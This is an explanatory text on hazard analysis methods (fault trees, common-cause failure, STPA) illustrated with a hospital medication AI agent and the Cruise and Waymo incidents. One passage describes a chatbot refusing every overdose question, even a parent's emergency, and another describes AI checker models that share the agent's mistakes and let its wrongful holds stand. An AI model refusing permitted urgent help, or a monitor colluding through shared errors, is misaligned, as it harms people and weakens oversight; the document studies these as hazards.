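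This happens because the priority number multiplies ratings that are only positions in an order. An occurrence rating of 4 means that a failure happens more often than one rated 3, but not necessarily twice as often as one rated 2. Suppose each step up the occurrence scale means that a failure happens ten times as often. If the attack's occurrence rating rose from 2 to 4, attacks would be a hundred times as common. If the factory also improved its monitoring enough to lower the detection rating from 8 to 4, the priority number would still be 160. To make up for the increase, the better monitoring would have to catch about 99% of the attacks that used to get through, and a detection rating of 4 doesn't guarantee that.

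The hospital's 80 wrongful holds and the share of them that no pharmacist releases in time were both real quantities, so the hospital could multiply them. Without such figures, it can rank failures by severity class, as aviation does, so that a frequent nuisance can't push a rare but fatal failure down the list.

### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event to its causes. Analysts start with a description of the system and put the event at the top of the tree. They ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach failures that they don't need to break down further. The resulting diagram shows all the combinations of failures that lead to the top event, often with the event's probability.

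Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to trace causes in very small steps. If no signal comes out of a component, it may have received no signal, or it may have received one and failed to pass it on. An analyst who skips a step and writes "no signal went in" as the cause will miss the second possibility. Analysts also may not count on a lucky failure to stop a dangerous chain of events. If the chain would continue as long as a certain part works normally, they must assume that the part does.

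Two kinds of gate connect the events. At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough. At an AND gate, all of them have to happen. If A and B are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more or less likely, the probabilities are:

A or B = A + B − (A × B)

A and B = A × B

When both probabilities are small, the last term of the first formula is tiny and analysts usually leave it out.

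The hospital could draw a tree for the event "a patient is harmed because the agent wrongly held an urgent drug". The numbers below are probabilities per urgent order, and there are 10,000 urgent orders a year.

| Event | Gate | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| The model misreads the patient's record | | 0.006 |
| The laboratory link supplies a wrong result | | 0.002 |
| The agent wrongly holds the order | OR: 0.006 + 0.002 | 0.008 |
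| No pharmacist releases it in time | | 0.1 |
| The patient is harmed | AND: 0.008 × 0.1 | 0.0008 |

This again gives eight harmed patients a year, but the tree also shows what causes the harm. Repairing the laboratory link would prevent harm to two of the eight, and halving the model's misreadings would prevent harm to three.

Loss failures and corrupt failures often have fault trees with opposite gates. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a pipe with two valves, one after the other. If either valve sticks shut, nothing flows, so "no flow" has an OR gate. Unwanted flow happens only if both valves let it through, so it has an AND gate. A second valve therefore protects against unwanted flow but increases the chance of no flow when it is needed.

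The hospital would face the same trade-off if it added a second AI program, a checker, that had to agree before any hold took effect. A wrongful hold would then need two mistakes, but a dangerous order would get through if either program missed it. If each program independently missed 1 dangerous order in 100, about 2 in 100 would get through. A hospital that drew only the tree for wrongful holds would see that the checker makes them less likely, but not that it lets more dangerous orders through.

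### Which methods find new hazards

Pumfrey classifies the methods by what analysts know at the start. In a HAZOP they know neither the causes nor the effects, so the team uses guide words to propose a deviation and then looks for both. In FMEA they know the causes, which are part failures, and look for the effects. In a fault tree they know the effect and look for its causes.

Analysts therefore can't use a fault tree to discover the hazard at its top. During the development of the Minuteman nuclear missile, analysts drew just three trees, including one for accidental ignition of the motor. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that these gave a complete overview of the system, but somebody had to choose the three events first. If the hospital's list contained only dangerous prescriptions, its engineers would draw a tree for a dangerous prescription that the agent misses. Even if they drew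 it perfectly, no branch would lead to a wrongful hold.

FMEA is in between, because it can lead to a hazard nobody had listed, as with the second patient in the laboratory mix-up, but only if that hazard starts with a failure somebody has listed. Experts disagree about how far to rely on it. The Civil Aviation Authority recommends FMECA for identifying hazards and allows teams to apply it to functions before they choose equipment. Stamatelatos and colleagues call it less than ideal for detecting hazards, and Pumfrey mainly sees it as a way to confirm that a finished design meets its requirements. Much of this disagreement is about names, since an FMECA of functions is nearly the same as functional hazard assessment.

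It makes sense for the hospital to find the hazards first, using functional hazard assessment and HAZOP or SHARD, and then draw a fault tree for each serious one. It can use FMEA to check the trees. Pumfrey says the two methods should find the same chains of events from opposite ends, so a chain that appears in only one of them is probably a mistake. The hospital can't save work by joining FMEA tables into a tree because, as Stamatelatos and colleagues warn, the tables don't show how failures combine.

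### When two failures share a cause

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is right only if the failures are independent. A *common-cause failure* happens when one cause disables several parts at about the same time. Stamatelatos and colleagues give hardware examples, such as valves installed backwards and never tested, or valves that a maintenance crew left in the wrong position. They warn that leaving such causes out of the analysis can make the top event look far less likely than it is.

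Suppose the hospital adds the checker to its tree. In tests, the checker fails to cancel one wrongful hold in ten. Three things must now go wrong for a patient to be harmed, and the probability is 0.008 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00008. The predicted number of harmed patients falls from eight a year to 0.8.

But the checker runs on the same underlying model as the agent and reads the same records. Of the 80 wrongful holds a year, 20 come from wrong laboratory results, and the checker lets all 20 stand because it reads the same results. The other 60 come from misreadings. Suppose the model misreads 30 of those records in the same way both times. The checker lets those 30 holds stand too. It catches nine in ten of the remaining 30 and misses three.

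| Wrongful holds a year | Agent | Left after the checker |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong laboratory result | 20 | 20 |
| Misreading that both programs make | 30 | 30 |
| Misreading that only the agent makes | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 80 | 53 |

If pharmacists still fail to release one in ten, 5.3 patients a year come to harm. The checker is still useful, but the tree underestimated the remaining harm by a factor of more than six. The hospital used the wrong probability for the checker. The correct rule is:

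A and B = A × (B, given that A has happened)

When the agent has wrongly held an order, the checker fails 53 times in 80, or about 66% of the time, not 10%. The one-in-ten figure for pharmacists may also be too optimistic for the 20 laboratory errors, because the pharmacists see the same wrong kidney results.

Shared mistakes remove much of the benefit of a second opinion, but they also remove some of its drawback, because fewer dangerous orders get through. If the agent and the checker each miss 1 in 100 dangerous orders but always miss the same ones, only 1 in 100 gets through instead of 2.

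PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*, the documentation for a reliability program, shows how to correct a tree. An OR gate replaces each part's failure, so that the part can fail either by itself or because of the shared cause. The simplest way to estimate the numbers is the *beta factor* model, which assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures, β, hits both parts at once. For two identical parts that each fail with probability *p*:

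both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If *p* is 1 in 100 and the parts fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, both fail about 11 times in 10,000, so even a small overlap in causes can account for most of the joint failures.

Chambers's proposal shows how easily the problem can be missed. In one scenario, the factory vehicle makes a dangerous navigation error once every ten years. Four safeguards could prevent a collision: software that detects anomalies (which fails 1 time in 10), an operator who can take over remotely (1 in 10), a separate laser-based system (1 in 100) and an emergency stop button (1 in 10). Multiplying the error rate by the four failure probabilities gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target.

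Chambers notes that the anomaly detector and the navigation software could fail together if their developers trained them on similar data, and concludes that nobody can assume safeguards are independent. The calculation still multiplies their failure probabilities as if they were. If the detector always failed along with the navigation, the result would be one collision in 100,000 years, which is the target. The remote control and the stop button both depend on an operator. If the same distracted person is responsible for both, they amount to one safeguard, and the result is one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate.

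### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The hospital could build the checker on a different company's model. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes, and recent measurements suggest that different models often do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and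 one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent test-takers too. But the agreement also makes majority votes less reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 1% of questions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

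*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. A surprising event also makes forecasters wrong in the same direction, even when they share no training data.

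Kim and colleagues also simulated companies that use AI to choose job applicants, with each company interviewing its top quarter. If 20 companies chose independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3% of applicants, would get no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, and good independent judges would have rejected them too, so not all of the difference comes from shared mistakes. Even so, multiplying the companies' rejection rates would have underestimated the share of applicants with no interviews by a factor of about 60.

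In the paper's closest test to an agent and its checker, one model marked another's answers. The marking models gave too much credit to less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They also gave too little credit to more accurate models. A weak checker in the hospital could therefore let the agent's wrongful holds stand and cancel correct ones.

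The hospital can't put any of these figures directly into its fault tree. Most of them measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. If the only choices are to hold an order or not, two wrong models always agree, so the hospital needs to know how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one is wrong. Suppose the agent wrongly holds 80 urgent orders, a second model would wrongly hold 70, and 50 of these are the same orders. At least one model is wrong on 100 orders, so the measure is 50%. For the fault tree, the hospital would instead divide the 50 shared mistakes by the agent's 80, which gives 62.5%.

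The hospital can measure this by running old urgent orders through the agent, collecting the wrongful holds, and counting how many each possible checker would let stand. At 8 wrongful holds per 1,000 urgent orders, it would need 25,000 orders, or two and a half years of records, to collect 200. The results might well favour a checker from another company. But no choice of model will solve the problem of the swapped kidney results unless the checker gets them directly from the laboratory rather than through the faulty link.

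## Hazards that arise when nothing has broken

The methods described so far start from a failure, such as a lost function, a late message or a broken part. But a system can also harm people when every part works as its builders intended.

Suppose the hospital changes its procedure so that pharmacists no longer release holds themselves. Instead, they approve the order and the agent lifts the hold. One morning a doctor stops a patient's blood thinner. At 14:00 another doctor orders a painkiller that makes bleeding worse, and the agent holds it because some of the blood thinner may still be in the patient's blood. At 14:05 a pharmacist opens the record, sees that the blood thinner has stopped, and works out that enough of it has worn off. At 14:10 the first doctor restarts the blood thinner, and the agent lets that order through because the patient isn't taking the painkiller yet. The pharmacist's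 screen doesn't update while a record is open, because its designers didn't want text to move while someone was reading. At 14:15 the pharmacist approves the painkiller and the agent lifts the hold. The patient gets both drugs and starts to bleed.

The record stored the new order immediately, and the screen showed the record as it stood at 14:05. The pharmacist made the right decision based on what the screen showed, and the agent lifted the hold because a pharmacist had approved the order. An engineer who listed the ways each part could break would not have included this accident.

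### Why failure is hard to define for a learned system

Calling something a failure requires a standard to judge it by. For an amplifier, the standard is a specification of what it should do. Developers often have no such specification for a learned system. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) points out that people often use machine learning because they can't specify the task.

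The hospital can write a rule that the agent must hold any order combining two named drugs, but it can't write a complete rule for understanding doctors' notes, in which "MS" might mean morphine sulphate or magnesium sulphate. For notes, it will probably set a statistical requirement, for example that the agent reads 99% of test notes correctly. An agent that reads 99.2% correctly meets that requirement even if one of its mistakes kills someone.

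In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers have borrowed the wrong methods from safety engineering. FMEA and similar methods come from hardware, where engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails at random. Software failures are systematic: they have a definite cause in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf adds that a search for broken parts can't find failures that arise from how the parts interact. She considers these methods even less suited to machine learning than to ordinary software, because developers design the learning process but don't specify what the model learns.

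Khlaaf also argues that *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values, is a system requirement. It describes what people want the system to do, whereas safety is about preventing harm to people and the environment. A system can do exactly what its developers want and still hurt someone. In one of her examples, a system requirement for a self-driving car might be that it gets into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, speed up or swerve too sharply. A car that always reached the correct lane by cutting in front of others would meet the first requirement and violate the second.

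Khlaaf therefore argues that developers should assess risk separately for each use of a model. She compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. For each use, developers would describe the conditions in which the system should work, including its users, interfaces and the people it might affect. They would then look for hazards under those conditions. She leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard.

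Khlaaf's objection to hardware methods is strongest where they rely on random failure rates. An FMEA table can still help analysts think of possible failures, even if nobody can fill in the rates, and Pai's work on "No Entry" signs shows that a model can have a meaningful failure probability. But accurate failure rates for the screen, the record and the agent would not have revealed the danger to the bleeding patient. Khlaaf doesn't dismiss ordinary faults, and mentions a case in which an invalid number in the software caused uncontrolled acceleration.

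### Judging the whole service

One reply is that the service as a whole did fail. The hospital wanted to stop patients from getting dangerous drug combinations, and a patient got one. Avižienis and colleagues would probably agree, since they judge failure by what people intend a system to do.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach. It defines an AI hazard as an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended functionality, which depends on the application. A program that sorts images fails to maintain it when it gets one label wrong. A program that screens job applicants may also need to be about equally accurate for men and women, so it can fall short even if its overall accuracy is excellent. The paper's hazards are causes such as biased training data or a poor choice of model, so its lists look very different from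 those that follow ISO/IEC's definition.

If the hospital judges the whole service, it can't excuse an accident by saying that every part met its specification. But the service's intended purpose may itself be harmful, which is Khlaaf's concern. The hospital can deal with this by including safety in the purpose, as Schnitzer and colleagues do when they describe a self-driving car's intended functionality as operating safely in any scenario. Every accident is then a failure by definition, but that definition doesn't help the hospital find the next one, so it still needs a method for predicting how a service made of working parts could fail.

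### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The car industry's method comes from ISO 21448, the standard it added for hazards that don't involve a malfunction. ISO (2022) changed the older definition of a hazard, in part by replacing "malfunctioning" behaviour with "hazardous" behaviour as the cause of harm.

The standard describes two types of functional insufficiency. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what people asked for. For example, a cruise control system might follow the car in front too closely because its specification doesn't adequately define the distance to keep. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as a sensor's maximum range.

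An insufficiency can go unnoticed until a *triggering condition*, a specific condition in a driving scenario, activates it and sets off a dangerous reaction. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The performance insufficiency is that the system isn't good enough at telling signs from cars. The triggering condition is whatever made this particular sign look like a car, perhaps its position on a bend.

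Some accidents happen only when several conditions occur together. ISO describes a car that steers itself on motorways while the driver supervises and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. In this example, harm occurs only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and another condition prevents the camera from detecting this. Testing the steering and the camera separately could miss this combination.

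In the hospital, the insufficiency of specification is that nobody required an approval to be based on the current record. The triggering condition is that a doctor changes a relevant drug while the pharmacist has the record open. The hospital can estimate how often this happens without needing a failure rate for any part. If pharmacists review 5,000 holds a year and a relevant change occurs during one review in 500, they approve or reject about ten orders a year based on outdated information.

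ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they need different remedies. ISO 26262 assumes the intended functionality is safe and guards against departures from it, while ISO 21448 addresses whether that functionality is safe in the first place. Developers following ISO 21448 also have to evaluate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, which is much harder than testing known ones.

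### Accurate output that causes harm

Smith and colleagues compare the learned component's output with three limits. The first is how close the output must be to the correct or best possible answer to count as accurate. The second is the requirement, which is usually looser, and an output that violates it has failed. The third is a safety threshold, based on what the whole system can tolerate.

Suppose a neural network estimates a car's distance from the edge of its lane. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 10 centimetres of the true distance, and it meets the requirement if it is within 30. The car can tolerate an error of 50 centimetres on a wide, empty road, but only 5 when it is beside a lorry at roadworks.

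| Error | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Wide road | Roadworks |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | Yes | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| 20 cm | No | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| 40 cm | No | No | Safe | Unsafe |

The 40-centimetre error is a failure on both roads but dangerous on only one. The 8-centimetre error is dangerous at the roadworks even though the network is accurate. Engineers could set a stricter requirement for roadworks only if they had anticipated them.

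Smith and colleagues use the term *hazard contribution modes* for the ways in which a learned component's output can lead to a hazard. They divide them by whether the output is accurate and whether developers would expect it from their earlier tests:

- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping system correctly locates lane markings that roadworkers have tried to remove, and follows them into the next lane.
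- **Expected, with error.** Small sensor errors add up until the lane edge seems farther away than it is.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** A drone has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions, and banks left when another aircraft suddenly appears head-on. This is often a good manoeuvre, but the rules of the air tell both aircraft to bank right, so they may turn into each other.
- **Unexpected, with error.** A system that detects pedestrians well on average misses someone in dark clothes against a dark background.

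A search for errors would miss the first and third modes. Both depend on what "accurate" means. Smith and colleagues measure accuracy against the answers that the developers trained the network to give. The lane-keeping system's developers hadn't considered removed markings, so the system counts as accurate by this measure, though one could say it was wrong because its job was to find the current lane, not the old one.

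Developers can reduce the expected modes by improving training data and tests, but for the unexpected ones they depend more on monitoring the system in use and on ways to recover. Smith and colleagues support the categories with examples rather than a trial, and don't regard them as complete.

### Control instead of reliability

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. People, software and rules have to keep a system within safe limits, and they can fail to do so even if nothing breaks. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, the first of which is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Slides from INCOSE, a society for systems engineers, also distinguish reliability from safety and state that preventing failures of components or functions is not enough to make a system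 safe.

One of Dobbe's examples is a Tesla that was steering itself in Florida in 2016 when a lorry crossed the road ahead. The car didn't brake, and its driver died. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing lorry, so a more reliable copy of the same system would have hit the lorry too. The NTSB also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

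Operator error is a product of the operator's working environment. After the patient bled, the hospital could tell pharmacists to reload the record before every approval, but they would probably forget sometimes, especially on a busy night. Changing the screen or the approval process would remove the reason for the mistake.

Dobbe also uses Leveson's idea of a *process model*, which is the representation that a controller, whether a person or a program, has of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen because this representation doesn't match reality. The pharmacist believed that the patient was no longer taking a blood thinner, which had been true ten minutes earlier.

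### STPA

Leveson and her colleague John Thomas turned these ideas into a method called *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). Their *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides it into four steps.

#### Losses and hazards

Analysts first ask the people with a stake in the system what they can't accept losing, such as lives, money, privacy or a mission. They then identify the hazards that could lead to these losses.

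The handbook defines a hazard as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. This is narrower than ISO/IEC's "potential source of harm". It must be something that the designers can control and that they never want to happen. An aircraft in flight could kill people, but that isn't a hazard in this sense, because people build aircraft to fly. Two aircraft too close together is a hazard. Likewise, a blood thinner is a potential source of harm, but the hospital needs blood thinners, so its list might be:

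- **H1:** A patient receives drugs that are dangerous together.
- **H2:** A patient doesn't receive an urgently needed drug in time.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave causes out of the hazards and to keep the list short, usually no more than seven to ten. H1 therefore covers a doctor's mistake that nobody checks, a dangerous order that the agent misses, and an approval based on an old record. An STPA list doesn't separate standing hazards from failure-induced ones, so a reviewer has to look at the later steps to see whether the analysts considered the agent's own failures.

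Analysts also turn each hazard into a constraint. For H1, patients must not receive drugs that are dangerous together. If they do, staff must notice and act before the patient comes to harm.

#### The control structure

In the second step, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends commands, called *control actions*, and receives feedback. In the hospital, doctors send orders, the agent holds them or lets them through, pharmacists approve held orders, and nurses give the drugs. Feedback includes blood tests, nurses' notes and the record on the pharmacist's screen.

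A control action doesn't have to succeed, so the diagram shows the doctor as a controller even though a nurse may rightly refuse to give a drug. Drawing the diagram can reveal missing feedback. Here, the pharmacist gets information when the record opens but gets no notice of later changes.

#### Unsafe control actions

Analysts then ask how each control action could lead to a hazard, and the handbook gives four ways. The action might not happen when it is needed, it might happen when it does harm, or it might happen too early, too late or in the wrong order. An action that lasts for a while might also stop too soon or continue too long. The table applies these four ways to the agent's hold.

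| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent doesn't hold a painkiller for a patient on a blood thinner | H1 |
| Provided | The agent holds a correct antibiotic for a patient with sepsis | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent holds the painkiller after the nurse has given it | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | The agent lifts the hold while the patient is on a blood thinner again | H1 |
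| Applied too long | The agent keeps holding the antibiotic after a pharmacist has approved it | H2 |

The first two rows are the familiar loss failure and corrupt failure, and an analyst using Pumfrey's guide words would have found most of the others. Each row describes the actual situation, not what the controller believes. The fourth row, for example, covers a patient taking a blood thinner, whatever the pharmacist's screen shows.

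Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. Even if they are, a table can still be incomplete, because analysts also have to think of the situations. If nobody considers that a doctor might stop a drug and then restart it, the table may lack its fourth row.

They also tell analysts to keep a row even if a safeguard exists. The hospital must therefore keep the fourth row even though a nurse might notice the blood thinner. Boeing, by contrast, gave unwanted MCAS activation a lower severity because it expected pilots to correct it.

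#### Loss scenarios

The last step is to ask why each unsafe control action might happen. A physical controller could break, or its decision rule could be wrong. It could receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or its process model could be wrong because feedback was false, misunderstood, late or missing. Analysts also consider cases where a safe command is not carried out properly.

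Thomas (2024) illustrates a wrong process model with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. As the lander's legs unfolded, they shook, and the sensors in them signalled a touchdown. The software therefore believed that the lander was on the ground and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors' response was normal and engineers knew about it, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. (This is the most likely explanation, since NASA never heard from the lander again.)

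For the fourth row, the analysts work backwards. The agent lifted the hold because its rule was to do so after an approval. The approval was unsafe because the pharmacist thought the patient had stopped taking the blood thinner. She thought so because her screen didn't show the change. The agent could read the up-to-date record, but its rule didn't require it to check again.

The analysts could therefore require the agent to compare the current record with the version the pharmacist saw. If a relevant drug or test result has changed, the agent would show her the change and ask her to decide again. The analysts could also require the screen to display an alert when a record changes. Neither requirement makes any part more reliable.

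This step depends heavily on the analysts' skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes a newer, more formal procedure, intended partly to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps in the scenarios easier to find. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has found more causes than older methods in every comparison, but they developed STPA, so independent tests matter more.

Researchers have started to use the method on AI systems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published sketch of a safety case for frontier AI and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a tool that uses language models to analyse hazards. One hazard identified there is that the tool emails a report before anyone has resolved the errors its own checks found. An engineer might then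 rely on a faulty analysis of an aircraft or an infusion pump.

### Adapting STPA for AI developers

The most detailed adaptation of STPA is PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon developed it in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) by applying STPA to three systems: a simple statistical model in the Netherlands that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, a program in Canada that learns how much insulin to give each patient through an artificial pancreas, and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards.

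Rismani did the analyses. For the sepsis model, she met the developers once and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin program, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. She then checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed the work. Students on a graduate course later tried out the guideline.

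The four steps worked for all three systems, but the researchers changed how analysts should interpret them. They widened what counts as a loss to include harms such as reduced patient privacy and less diverse art. They also drew the system's boundaries to include collecting data, building the model and using it. Developers can choose the data and the design, but they have little control over what the model learns, so a boundary around the model alone would contain few things they could change.

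Control can also shift from people to the system. The sepsis model is supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on its warnings, it effectively controls them. The same could happen with the medication agent if managers disciplined pharmacists for overruling it. Its holds would no longer be advice, even though nobody had changed its software.

The unsafe control actions were of three main kinds. Some were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Others were poor design decisions or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for filtering out harmful images. A third kind came from poor communication, for example when a team gets incomplete safety requirements or too little time to meet them. Rismani and colleagues also describe a case that an audit of the sepsis model alone would miss. Even if the model's accuracy is acceptable, a doctor who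 misunderstands or over-trusts a warning could make the wrong diagnosis.

They identify one type of loss scenario as unique to AI, in which a model's capabilities change through retraining, updates or wider use, and the existing safeguards no longer suit the model. This matters for a hospital whose supplier updates its language model every few months, but it seems less new than they suggest. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, already warns that safe designs often become unsafe when later changes violate the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. With AI, the main differences are that this happens more often and that it is harder to see what has changed.

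The study shows that STPA can produce specific results for quite different AI systems, though none of the three was an agent like the hospital's. It doesn't show that PHASE finds more hazards than ordinary STPA or a good brainstorm, because Rismani and colleagues didn't compare them. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and suggest having several analysts compare their lists.

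### Failure-induced, or a third class?

The hospital still has to decide where to list these hazards. It could treat them as failure-induced hazards or create a third class for harm without failure.

Hazards that arise without a failure need a third class because people who look for failures tend to find only failures, which is why carmakers needed a second standard. The remedies also differ, since a spare part or a more reliable computer would not have helped the bleeding patient.

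One argument against separating failures from performance insufficiencies is that the boundary is hard to draw. When the agent misreads "MS", some engineers would call it a failure and others a performance insufficiency. If they must classify the hazard before recording it, they may argue about the label or assume the hazard is on someone else's list.

Fowler's arithmetic gives another reason. The hospital's original total was 23 harmful events a year. Suppose approvals based on outdated records add two more, in which the drugs were already a dangerous combination and the agent failed to keep them apart. The total is then 25, whether the hospital counts these two events as loss failures or says that the agent as designed could never have prevented them.

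The case is different when the agent causes new harm while following its specification. Suppose its fixed morphine limit leaves three dying patients a year in severe pain while they wait for a pharmacist. Without the agent, they would have had their morphine on time. Fowler's equation counts harm caused by the safety function itself only in the term for corrupt failures. If the hospital insists that the agent didn't fail, the calculation omits these three events and the result is 25 instead of 28.

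It therefore makes more sense to judge failure by the whole service and group these hazards with the failure-induced ones. That group then also includes hazards from a model that pursues a goal nobody intended, even if its software runs perfectly. The hospital should still search for these hazards separately, because FMEA and similar methods start from failures. For each hazard on the list, its analysts can ask what would have to break to cause it, and then how it could arise if nothing broke.

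## Hazards created by safeguards and fallback actions

When analysts find a hazard, engineers often add a safeguard, such as an alarm, a second check or an automatic stop. Each safeguard is a new function that can fail or do harm like any other. For example, the medication agent's hold does harm when it delays an antibiotic.

Many safeguards put a system into a *fallback*, a simpler way of operating that its designers consider safe. For example, a machine stops, a reactor shuts down, a chatbot refuses to answer, or a computer hands control to a person. A fallback can cause harm when a detector triggers it, rightly or wrongly, in a situation where the fallback itself is dangerous. A chatbot that refuses every question about overdoses will also refuse a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills.

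### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

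Cruise commissioned two reports and filed them with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes.

Exponent found that the car's software detected a collision but got its location wrong. To locate an impact, the software used the latest tracking data for nearby objects. Just before this impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the tracking data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact.

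Because the software had taken the collision for a side impact, the car began an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over to get away from traffic. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented this second movement. The software had stopped recognising the woman as a person, but after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person anyway. Exponent also found no hardware or software faults. The car stopped only because her body disturbed the rotation of the wheels, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

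The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. Pulling over makes it less likely that another vehicle will hit the stopped car, but it is a terrible choice when somebody is under the car.

Cruise also had remote staff in Arizona as a human fallback. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars, which had stopped and blocked traffic, may have encouraged the company to make its cars move so soon after a crash. If so, Cruise added this hazard while trying to reduce the one posed by stopped cars.

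The list needed to include the hazard "the car moves after a collision while a person is under it or caught on it". Quinn Emanuel and Exponent did not review Cruise's safety processes, so it isn't clear whether the company had listed it. Analysts could find this hazard without anticipating the Nissan's involvement, by taking the function "pull over after a collision" and asking where the person might be: in front of the car, beside it, behind it or under it. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical", but the car only needed to stay where it was until someone had checked.

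Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concludes in its summary that the car might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. Koopman uses a calculation from the same report to argue that it could have, by braking as soon as she entered its lane. They agree about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

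### The San Francisco power cut

Koopman recommends that, after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Two years after the Cruise crash, driverless taxis in the same city caused problems by waiting.

The cars belonged to Waymo, a sister company of Google. They treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation from a remote worker before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they worked well in smaller power cuts.

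On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests to remote staff rose well above their usual level and staff took longer to answer, so some cars stood at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

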